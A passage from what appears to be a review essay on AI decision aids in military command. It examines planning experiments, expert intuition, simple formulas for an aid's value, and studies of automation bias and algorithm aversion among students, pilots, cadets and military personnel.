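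Neither study solves the problem of hindsight. With outside experts, different people scored the process and the outcome, but the evidence about process still came from accounts by people who knew how each crisis had ended. A fiasco leads to inquiries, hostile memoirs and books about what the president's advisers overlooked, while few people look for overlooked options after a success. Historical accounts of failures would therefore contain more symptoms even if presidents had deliberated equally well every time, and a coder who scored those accounts accurately would reproduce the difference.

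The record can also be wrong in other ways. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) re-examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best-documented of the 19 cases. He argued that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that looked incomplete in light of new evidence, and he questioned their criteria and conclusions. If the sources were misleading for the best-known case, those for the less famous cases are unlikely to be more reliable.

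A stricter test would have coders read only documents written before the outcome, with names and places removed, although they would probably still recognise a crisis as famous as the one over Cuba. The two studies still make it plausible that careful deliberation helps at the strategic level, because they found similar patterns in different periods. They cannot establish how much it helps, and neither tested software. A software aid might reduce some of the seven symptoms, for instance by finding more alternatives or more information, but a president might still not reconsider an option he had already rejected.

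### Does comparing more options produce a better plan?

At the tactical level, researchers can run experiments instead of reading histories. Thunholm did this to test whether the traditional way of planning, in which planners develop several full courses of action, was worth the time it took.

The Swedish Army's regulations of 1995 set out 21 steps to complete before anyone wrote an order. Thunholm writes that, in training, an officer had to work out at least two things the enemy might do and three fairly detailed plans for his own side, each running to the end of the battle. He then scored the three plans against a list of factors and recommended one. Thunholm thought this left officers too little time to understand the situation. He also doubted that three plans on paper could capture a real fight, because the enemy reacts to each move and changes the problem.

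His alternative, called Planning Under Time-pressure, has three stages. The commander and staff first agree on what they must accomplish and picture the end state. Next they assess the situation, sketch possible concepts and set criteria for success. They then develop one credible plan, war-game it, fix its weaknesses and decide. They spend their remaining effort on orders for the first step and on preparing for events that don't go to plan. They need only a plan that is good enough, rather than the best of several as in the traditional method.

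*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments that compared a new planning method with the army's. Officers decided significantly faster with the new method. Average plan quality was the same for both methods in the first experiment and higher with the new one in the second. Participants also felt less time pressure with the new method and rated it 5.1 as a tool for realistic conditions, compared with 2.7 for the army's.

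They also felt more confident in their decisions, though confidence is weak evidence that a plan is good. More tellingly, 90 per cent committed to a course of action earlier than they should have according to the model, though individual timing varied widely. Officers who have already chosen are unlikely to gain much from a formal comparison.

Thunholm invented the method he was testing, so an independent replication would be more convincing. The experiments also tested tactical planning, so they do not establish that Schwarzkopf's staff, with months to plan, should have considered only one campaign. Still, producing equally good plans in less time is useful when subordinate headquarters are waiting for the order.

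The results have opposing implications for AI aids. Software that produces three plans instead of one speeds up a step that may add little, and officers then have to read all three. But much of the case against comparing options was that it took too long, and software could make the comparison much faster. That would address Thunholm's objection about time, but not his objection about an enemy who reacts, unless the software can also predict the reactions.

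### When can an expert's first idea be trusted?

Faster planning works only if the commander's first idea is usually decent. Gary Klein, who studied the fire officers, had spent much of his career encouraging people to rely on expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had long run experiments in which intuition failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

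In their account, expert intuition is the same kind of recognition that Klein had found in the fire officers. It can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues to what is going on, and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated and experienced experts made long-term political forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that more practice would not have helped because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

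A regular environment can still be full of uncertainty. A good poker player loses many hands, but skill improves the player's odds and shows in the results over time. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same group as poker. That seems right for some of an officer's work, such as reading terrain or judging how long a company needs to cross a river, but wrong for predicting whether a foreign government will back down, which looks much more like the political forecasting Tetlock studied.

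Kahneman and Klein's own evidence supports dividing war this way. They cite a review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experienced people in them performed well. Photo interpreters were on the good list, while intelligence analysts, who may work in the same headquarters, were on the poor one. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at only some of their tasks, which Kahneman and Klein consider normal. Long service is therefore a reason to trust an officer's judgement only about the kinds of things he has had the chance to learn.

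Even at a low level of command, officers may lack the right conditions for learning from experience. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an AEGIS cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner during a surface battle after mistaking it for an attacking aircraft. Few officers ever face a possible air attack during such a battle, let alone often enough to learn from their mistakes. Exercises can provide some of the missing experience, but only for situations that their designers think of.

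In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a commander who suspects that a village is hostile might raid it repeatedly and see his suspicion confirmed when the raids drive its young men to take up arms.

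Officers cannot use their own confidence to tell good intuitions from bad ones. While serving in the Israel Defense Forces, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would do in training and later in combat. Statistics from the officer school indicated that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if there is little of it, so they may trust several reports that agree only because they all come from one unreliable informant.

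Simple formulas can beat experts in some of these cases. Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in 1954 and found that statistical predictions were more accurate than human judges, most of them clinical psychologists, in almost every comparison, although the formulas used only part of the information. One reason is that people often judge the same case differently on different days. Goldberg later built a formula for each of 29 clinicians that imitated how that clinician used the results of a personality test. The formulas almost always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. So an aid can help even when it uses no information that the expert lacks. Building one requires past cases with known answers, or the judgements of people who can already do the task reasonably well.

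### What analysis is worth

A small piece of arithmetic brings these points together. It is an illustration only, and nobody has fitted it to military data.

Suppose a commander has *n* options and exactly one of them is right. The right one is worth *V*, which might stand for lives saved or time gained, and the others are worth nothing. If the commander has no idea which is right and guesses, the chance of success is 1/*n*, so the guess is worth *V*/*n* on average. Now add an aid that picks the right option with probability *a*, and suppose the commander always follows it. The decision is then worth *aV* on average. The aid adds the difference:

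gain = *V*(*a* − 1/*n*)

| Number of options | Chance of guessing right | Chance that the aid is right | Gain from the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 0.3*V* |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 0.15*V* |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | −0.05*V* |

When orders leave a company only one option, analysis cannot improve the choice, though it might help the company carry out the order. Analysis can add more when there are more options, because a guess is more likely to be wrong. A perfect aid would add 0.5*V* with two options and 0.8*V* with five. A random guess among five options is right only 20 per cent of the time, so an aid with 35 per cent accuracy still improves the decision, but one with 15 per cent accuracy makes it worse.

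Real commanders seldom guess, and if a commander would find the right option with probability *h* unaided, the gain from the aid becomes *V*(*a* − *h*). With two options, the 80 per cent aid adds 0.3*V* for a novice who is right half the time and 0.05*V* for a veteran who is right 75 per cent of the time, but it takes away 0.1*V* for a veteran who is right 90 per cent of the time. Officers who have had regular cues and good feedback, the conditions for expert intuition, should have a high *h*. Those conditions also produce good training data, so *a* and *h* may often rise together, leaving a smaller gap than the aid's accuracy suggests.

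Delay reduces the gain from using the aid. Suppose that waiting for the aid loses a share *d* of what the right choice was worth, and that the commander can decide unaided without delay. The gain is then *V*[*a*(1 − *d*) − *h*]. If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, the commander is right 70 per cent of the time, and the delay loses 15 per cent of the value, the result is 0.68*V* − 0.7*V*, a small loss even though the aid is more accurate than the commander.

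*The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making* (Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella, 1998) reports a similar result from 74 simulator sessions with 29 top Israeli air force commanders. The commanders sent aircraft to intercept enemy planes, with complete or incomplete information and sometimes under time pressure. Complete information usually improved their performance. But it did not help mid-level field commanders under time pressure, while the most senior, strategic commanders showed a different pattern. The senior group also tended to change their earlier decisions less often.

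This is the closest available evidence on how the same help works at different levels of command, but it has two limits. First, the help was a fuller display of information, with no AI advice. Second, both groups did the same job in the simulator, so the difference between them is between people who held different posts and may come from experience or selection. We cannot tell from it how fuller information affects a strategic decision compared with a tactical one.

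The remaining factor is the accuracy of the aid. *Artificial Intelligence* (Ogîgău-Neamțiu, 2026), a conceptual paper from a Romanian defence institute, divides decisions into three groups. Under certainty, the outcome of each option is known, as when a computer calculates the path of a shell. Under risk, outcomes vary but past data give usable probabilities, as with equipment failures. Under uncertainty, neither the possible outcomes nor their probabilities are reliably known. AI does best in the first group. In the second, its value depends on whether the situation resembles the training data and whether the probabilities stay the same, and a capable enemy will try to prevent both.

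All three groups occur at every level of command. A strategic leader may know with near certainty how many ships can unload in a month, while a platoon can meet an ambush unlike any in the records. But there are generally many past examples of tactical tasks such as recognising vehicles, and few of decisions about war.

Higher levels of command therefore tend to have more to gain from good analysis but less data to make it good, and under the formula either effect can outweigh the other. If an aid to a strategic leader with five options were right 60 per cent of the time, it would add 0.4*V*, a larger share of what is at stake than the 0.3*V* from the tactical aid with two options. At 35 per cent it would add a smaller share than the tactical aid, and at 15 per cent it would do harm. *V* itself is usually far larger at the top, which magnifies both benefit and harm, but small tactical gains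 can add up over thousands of decisions.

It is also much harder to tell whether an aid is useful or harmful at the strategic level. Suppose testers try an aid on 19 crises, the number Herek and his colleagues studied, each with five options, and approve it if it gets at least five right. They would approve a harmful aid that is right 15 per cent of the time in about one test in seven, and reject a useful aid that is right 35 per cent of the time about as often. Those error rates might be tolerable, but the 19 crises in the study took thirty years to happen, and the testers would first have to agree on the right answer in each.

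## When do people rely too much on automated advice?

The formula for what an aid adds assumed that the commander always follows the aid's advice. Real users follow some of the advice and reject the rest. They can lose the benefit of an accurate aid by overruling it, or adopt its mistakes by accepting everything it recommends.

People rely too much on automated advice when they act on wrong output that a proper check would have rejected. Handing a task to a machine is not in itself over-reliance. The US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this case to argue that putting a person in the loop does not automatically make a machine safer.

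Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the two errors it usually leads to. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an analyst using a program that scans drone video for military vehicles might overlook a plainly visible tank under a net because the program missed it. In an error of commission, a person follows a system's wrong advice. The same analyst might report a missile launcher because the program gave that label to a school bus, even though the bus's windows were easy to see.

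Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than one should because it has worked well so far. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link complacency to errors made when the automation gives no advice, and automation bias to errors made when its advice is wrong. Other psychologists count both errors as automation bias. The distinction is useful because an analyst who misses the tank has probably not looked, whereas an analyst who reports the bus may have looked and discounted what they saw.

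Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS *Vincennes* as an example. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner, but the crew overrode the system.

### An experiment with a faulty monitor

The best-known experiment on automation bias is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

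Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students had only the map and gauges, while the other half also had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

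The aid gave no instruction on six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction on another six. The students who used it knew that it could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so they could have caught every failure by looking at another part of the same screen.

Students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

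According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. However, the figures in the NASA report add up to a more favourable result for the aid.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
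| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other figures from the total, and the researchers counted any response to a silent event as noticing it. With those provisos, students with the aid got about 11 more of the ordinary events right than unaided students did, but about six fewer of the events where the aid failed. That is a net gain of five events in 100.

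The students did only slightly better than the aid alone, though. Anyone who always followed its advice would have got 88 events right, and the students got 88.67. They corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors, but went wrong on about five of the 88 events it got right.

Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it and found the session just as difficult, so there is no sign that letting the aid watch the gauges helped them concentrate on flying. Such a benefit could have made their reliance on the aid a sensible use of attention rather than a bias.

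On average, participants underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Participants who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that telling people an aid's error rate may not be enough to make them check it.

Officers seldom use an aid alone, so a second experiment in the same report is especially relevant to command. Skitka had 48 students work alone and another 96 work in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to watch the displays and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Out of six possible errors of each kind, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and having a second person made no significant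 difference to either. The second person was partly busy with other work, as most people in a headquarters are.

### Why a steadily accurate aid gets less checking

People tend to check an automated aid least when it is consistently accurate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low.

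A likely reason is that occasional failures remind people to check and give them practice in spotting mistakes. When an aid has not failed for weeks, checks find nothing and people stop making them. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot system and praised its performance. He knew far more about the product than an ordinary driver, but according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, he also wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

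It makes sense to check a better aid less often. Suppose the aid is wrong with probability *p*, a check would catch the error with probability *q*, acting on the error would cost *L*, and the check itself costs *c* in time and attention. The check is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

If the aid's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the same check catches a tenth as many errors, so a person who then checks less may be behaving sensibly. The students' behaviour is harder to defend because glancing at a gauge took so little effort.

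By the same formula, the right amount of checking should vary with the level of command. An analyst who receives hundreds of vehicle detections an hour cannot investigate each one, and most of them matter little. National leaders make few decisions about war and usually have time to ask for a second opinion, and an error could be catastrophic. They should therefore check almost everything important, though the formula does not show whether they do.

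People who accept a larger share of an aid's errors can still make fewer errors overall if the aid is wrong less often. Suppose one aid is right 80 times in 100 and its users accept 40 per cent of its mistakes, while another is right 99 times in 100 and its users accept 90 per cent of its mistakes. Users of the first aid accept eight errors in every 100 decisions and users of the second accept fewer than one, so an army should prefer the second.

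The second aid becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the enemy starts using decoys that reduce the aid's accuracy from 99 to 70 per cent, and users still accept 90 per cent of its mistakes, they will make 27 errors in 100 decisions. In laboratory gauge-monitoring tasks, no opponent is trying to make the aid less accurate.

People may also carry trust from one system to another. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita mention research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system trusted other, possibly less capable systems just as much. If officers do the same, using a program that recognises vehicles very well could make them too ready to trust a campaign plan shown on the same screen.

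### Time pressure, workload and expertise

Time pressure makes automated advice harder to check. A crew with 20 seconds to identify an aircraft may do best to accept an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, because a proper check would take longer than they have. Some of what looks like over-reliance under time pressure is therefore the best choice available. But people under time pressure also tend to stick to one way of solving a problem, even when it is a poor one. If a crew usually follows the display's recommendations, they may keep doing so after the recommendations stop making sense, or when they have ten minutes to check them.

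An officer can rely too much on automated advice when busy, because there is less attention left for checking it, but also when there is too little to do and concentration lapses. In Skitka's first experiment, students who found the task easy tended to follow more wrong instructions. This is one reason to doubt that an aid will improve decisions simply by giving a tired staff less to do.

Expertise does not reliably prevent people from relying too much on automated advice. Radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when a decision aid made wrong recommendations about mammograms, although the less experienced ones were more likely to follow it. But among airline pilots, researchers have found that the more experienced were more prone to errors of omission. Skitka also reports that automation bias persisted among professional pilots who flew a simulator in pairs, though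 that test had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

These results make more sense if we separate being able to spot a mistake from looking for one. Experience clearly helps people spot mistakes, so an experienced radiologist who examines the image herself is more likely to recognise that a recommendation is wrong. But experience may not make people look, and after years of uneventful flights a pilot could even conclude that looking is pointless. In an army, young battalion planners may read a machine's draft closely and miss its flaws, while a veteran colonel who would have seen them at once signs it without reading it. This last example is only an inference, though the comparison with pilots and radiologists makes it plausible.

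### Giving the aid more of the task

The students' aid gave them instructions. Other aids only gather or interpret information and leave the decision to the user. An aid's errors should do more damage when it performs more of the four functions that designers can automate.

Pooled results from 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation broadly support this. As automation took over more of the task, people performed better while it worked. They also tended to be less aware of what was going on, and to do worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Engineering psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

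The losses seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. A plausible reason is that a recommendation lets people skip the thinking they would still have to do if they received only a picture of the situation. For a headquarters, this suggests that software that maps the enemy's likely positions is safer than software that recommends where to attack, provided the staff are able to do the planning themselves.

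This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the experiments mostly tested how well people took over after the aid had broken down completely and they knew it had stopped working. An aid that keeps giving confident but wrong advice is a different problem, and the students' commission errors are better evidence about it. Second, results varied between experiments. Some showed the expected trade-off, others showed none, and in a few a medium degree of automation worked best.

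Jamieson and Skraaning raise a deeper objection in a published reply to a fellow researcher. They doubt that results like those of the 18 experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from interactions nobody can foresee. They would rather study complex work directly and derive principles from it. If they are right about control rooms, their objection applies even more strongly to a corps headquarters, where hundreds of people use dozens of systems against an enemy. In that case, the lumberjack effect is a good reason to test what happens when a planning aid fails, but a poor basis for estimating how serious the consequences would be.

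### How a person and an aid can do worse than the aid alone

Suppose an officer has to make 100 choices between two options, such as whether a vehicle is hostile or friendly. An aid recommends the right answer in 90 cases and the wrong one in 10. The officer rejects 9 of the 90 right recommendations and accepts 7 of the 10 wrong ones.

The officer follows 81 of the 90 right recommendations and rejects nine. The officer also follows seven of the ten wrong ones and rejects three, and those three rejections lead to the right choice because there are only two options. The officer therefore gets 81 + 3 = 84 choices right, six fewer than the aid would have got alone.

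In general, if the aid is right with probability *a*, and the officer rejects a share *r* of its right advice and accepts a share *w* of its wrong advice, the officer is right with probability

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

The officer does better than the aid alone only if he corrects more mistakes than he introduces by overruling it. This gets harder as the aid improves, because it makes fewer mistakes for him to correct and gives more right answers that he might overrule. The table shows an officer with the same habits using three different aids.

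| Aid right, out of 100 | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Officer right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| 75 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 90 | 81 | 3 | 84 |

The officer's decisions are better than a poor aid's advice, about as good as a middling aid's and worse than a good aid's. His habits would probably change with the aid, but the basic difficulty would remain. If he still rejected nine of the best aid's right answers, he would have to catch all ten of its mistakes to do better than the aid alone.

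The officer accepts most of the bad advice he receives, so he is over-relying on the aid. Yet he would score 90 if he relied on it completely. He scores below the aid because he rejects nine correct recommendations. Suppose his superiors notice the seven errors he accepted and tell him to be more sceptical. He then rejects 20% of the correct advice and accepts only 40% of the wrong advice. This gives him 72 + 6 = 78 right decisions, which is worse than before, even though he catches twice as many of the aid's mistakes.

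Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion, although a person can have neither. That may be true of someone's general attitude to machines, but an officer who generally trusts an aid can still overrule it when it is right, and the harm adds up over many decisions. A test that measures only how often people follow bad advice, or only how often they reject good advice, will be misleading about an aid's value.

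Wrong advice is also harder to correct when there are more options. If the officer has five options, rejecting wrong advice leaves four, and only one of those is correct. If he picks among them at random, his three rejections produce less than one right answer on average, and his score falls to just under 82. Commanders at higher levels are more likely to face several quite different plans than a choice between two labels, so suspecting that the software is wrong helps them less, because they also need a good alternative.

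In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

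One explanation is that, as in the officer's arithmetic, habits that help people with a weak aid hurt them with a strong one. Another is that people who are better than the AI at a task can probably also tell when it is wrong.

These results don't mean that armies should remove either the officer or the aid. Comparing the pair with whichever does better alone is a strict test. If the officer would have got 75 choices right alone, the aid has raised his score to 84, a large improvement even though the aid alone would have reached 90. There are also legal and moral reasons to keep a person responsible for a decision to use force. An army can learn which of the two is better only where it can score their answers, which is far easier for recognising vehicles than for choosing between campaigns.

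### Does the pattern hold for newer AI?

Much of this evidence is older than the language models that armed forces have begun to use. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the comparison between people, AI and the two combined. Its developers registered the protocol in advance, but AI agents find and read the studies and extract the results with very little human involvement. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

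The shortfall is larger than the earlier figure of 0.23, but the intervals overlap a good deal, so the difference is not good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI. The students' experiment also shows why a person should check some of the agents' work. Still, the older result seems to hold when newer studies are added.

Both figures are averages over many kinds of task and system, so neither is an estimate for language models alone. It is probably harder to judge when to rely on a language model. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin observe that AI errors are now often plausible but false output instead of obvious failures. The students could compare the aid's instruction with a gauge that was always right. An officer reading a fluent summary of enemy movements may have nothing similar on the screen, and might have to check the summary against the original reports.

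A language model's advice also tends to come in larger pieces. Suppose a draft plan rests on 20 factual claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is about 36 per cent. An officer who accepts the whole plan will usually accept some errors with it, while rejecting it will usually throw away a lot of good work. He can correct it line by line instead, but that takes time and knowledge, and the plan was supposed to save him that effort.

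But an officer can ask a language model for its sources or for arguments against its own plan, which the students could not do with their gauge monitor. Whether this helps the officer judge when to rely on the model depends on whether the answers are accurate and the officer checks them. A second plausible answer from the same model only weakly confirms the first.

### From the screen to the command post

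Most participants in the gauge experiments were students who received course credit, and missing an event harmed no one. They learned the task in minutes and worked with one aid, and every event had a correct answer. The exact error rates from these experiments do not transfer to war. A commander may take decisions far more seriously than a student monitoring gauges, but may also be exhausted, frightened and short of time.

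The results apply best to people who do similar work. A soldier who watches a feed for alerts, or an analyst who confirms vehicles that software has flagged, has much the same job as the students. These jobs exist at every level of command, since a theatre headquarters has its own analysts, but they mostly serve decisions about single fights and strikes. In such work, the experiments give good reason to expect that people will miss some of the things the software misses and accept some of its errors, even when they can see the evidence.

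These findings are a much weaker guide to how a general chooses between campaign plans. The general usually receives advice from officers and may not know which parts came from software. Those officers might catch the software's errors, or each might assume that someone else has. The experiment with pairs of students is a reason not to count on a second person to catch errors. But a staff is larger than a pair, and its members have different specialities and can argue with one another.

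Command also calls for a different comparison, because the students without the aid had no adviser, whereas a commander without AI still has a staff that can be wrong. People may defer to a confident intelligence officer as readily as to a program. To find out how much over-reliance is specific to machines, researchers need to give some people the same advice from a human. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin designed their experiment with American officer cadets and members of the public this way.

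Having more time does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local branch managers. The system did not use AI, and nobody had to decide in seconds. Its users still accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them, even though this meant believing that hundreds of managers had turned to theft and fraud. A ministry or a theatre headquarters could make the same kind of mistake even with weeks to decide.

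Levels of command may differ more in the feedback they get than in the time they have. A crew that misidentifies a vehicle in training can find out within minutes, and so learn when the aid fails. Senior leaders may wait years to find out whether advice about an adversary's intentions was right, or may never find out. Their aid could seem consistently accurate only because events have not yet exposed its errors, and people tend to check an aid least when it seems consistently accurate.

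## Do soldiers and officers defer to AI or resist it?

Most participants in experiments on automation bias were students, pilots or radiologists, and soldiers might behave differently. Military training teaches people to follow procedures, which could make them defer to a machine, but it also teaches them to check a target before they fire. A few recent studies have tested military groups, from officer cadets to senior officers at war colleges. Some results seem to contradict each other, largely because the studies measured different things.

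### Nine countries, one aircraft

The largest study tested civilians, but West Point cadets later did the same task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

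In most rounds, a "team member" then offered advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in development, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was fully tested, they switched more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm, but when it was still in testing, they switched more often for the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst.

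The study's main finding is that people's willingness to switch when the adviser was an algorithm varied with their background in AI, which the researchers measured with questions on knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed rely on it about as much as they should.

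The switching rates alone don't establish that last part, because a fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that well-informed people rejected more bad advice or more good advice. Another result does support Horowitz and Kahn. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made on an algorithm's advice were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with an extensive one.

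Participants who did worse in practice switched their answers on an algorithm's advice more often, which is reasonable if they were guessing. Those who got none of the five practice rounds right later switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. The average practice score was 2.65, barely better than guessing.

Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a fair substitute for the military in identifying aircraft. Fairly junior personnel would do this task in practice, and the two researchers saw no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. They later tested that assumption with a third colleague.

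### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They had invited 529 from a compulsory course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. When the adviser was an AI, cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592). Cadets failed to switch to right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public in 45.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that the cadets had less automation bias than the public but about as much algorithm aversion, and that aversion was much more common than bias in both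 groups.

The finding about wrong advice holds up. The percentages are low partly because they are calculated over all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, even though the advice was wrong in only about half of them. In a statistical model limited to the rounds with wrong advice, the rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, so cadets still made this mistake less than half as often.

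The finding that cadets rejected correct advice is much less reliable. If the advice was correct in half of their 516 rounds, or 258, then 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down 89 per cent of the correct advice they received. The 229 probably include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already correct. A cadet who answers "enemy" and keeps that answer after the algorithm gives the same one has not rejected its advice.

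The published figures allow a rough correction if first answers in these rounds were as accurate as during practice, when cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. Right advice would then have contradicted about 59 of the cadets' answers, and the cadets would have kept their wrong answer in about 30 of those cases, or half. By the same calculation, the public would have kept their wrong answer in about 80 per cent of cases. These numbers are approximate because first answers may have been more or less accurate than during practice, but they suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice.

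Participants who kept a wrong answer also weren't necessarily averse to algorithms. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are only two answers. A cadet who could identify 77 per cent of aircraft unaided would have done best to ignore it. Participants could not have known this from the adviser's description, so the experiment measures how willing they were to defer, but it cannot show whether they would defer too little to a reliable aid.

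Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds after advice from an algorithm and 6.1 per cent after advice from a human, which is not a significant difference. Some of what looks like automation bias in the cadets may therefore be a general willingness to listen to advisers. They switched more often when the adviser was fully tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). Neither the kind of adviser nor its testing made much difference to the young civilians. The paper's tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but cadets switch much less than the public in both.

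The cadets may have done better because of their military training, but they also knew more about AI and were more skilled at the task. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for those two differences and for age, sex and trust in AI. However, the model does not adjust for the three years between the surveys, when chatbots became widely used, or for the civilians coming from nine countries and the cadets from one selective academy. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training made the difference. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to notice something that the aid had missed.

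### Approving strikes on a replica system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to a real decision to kill someone than a quiz on identifying aircraft does. Its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision support system used in targeting and tested how it affected participants' decisions.

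Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

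*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, tested whether personnel would defer more to AI or rely more on human assessments. The participants trusted the human source more. This result counts against the common fear that soldiers will give a machine's output special authority because it seems objective.

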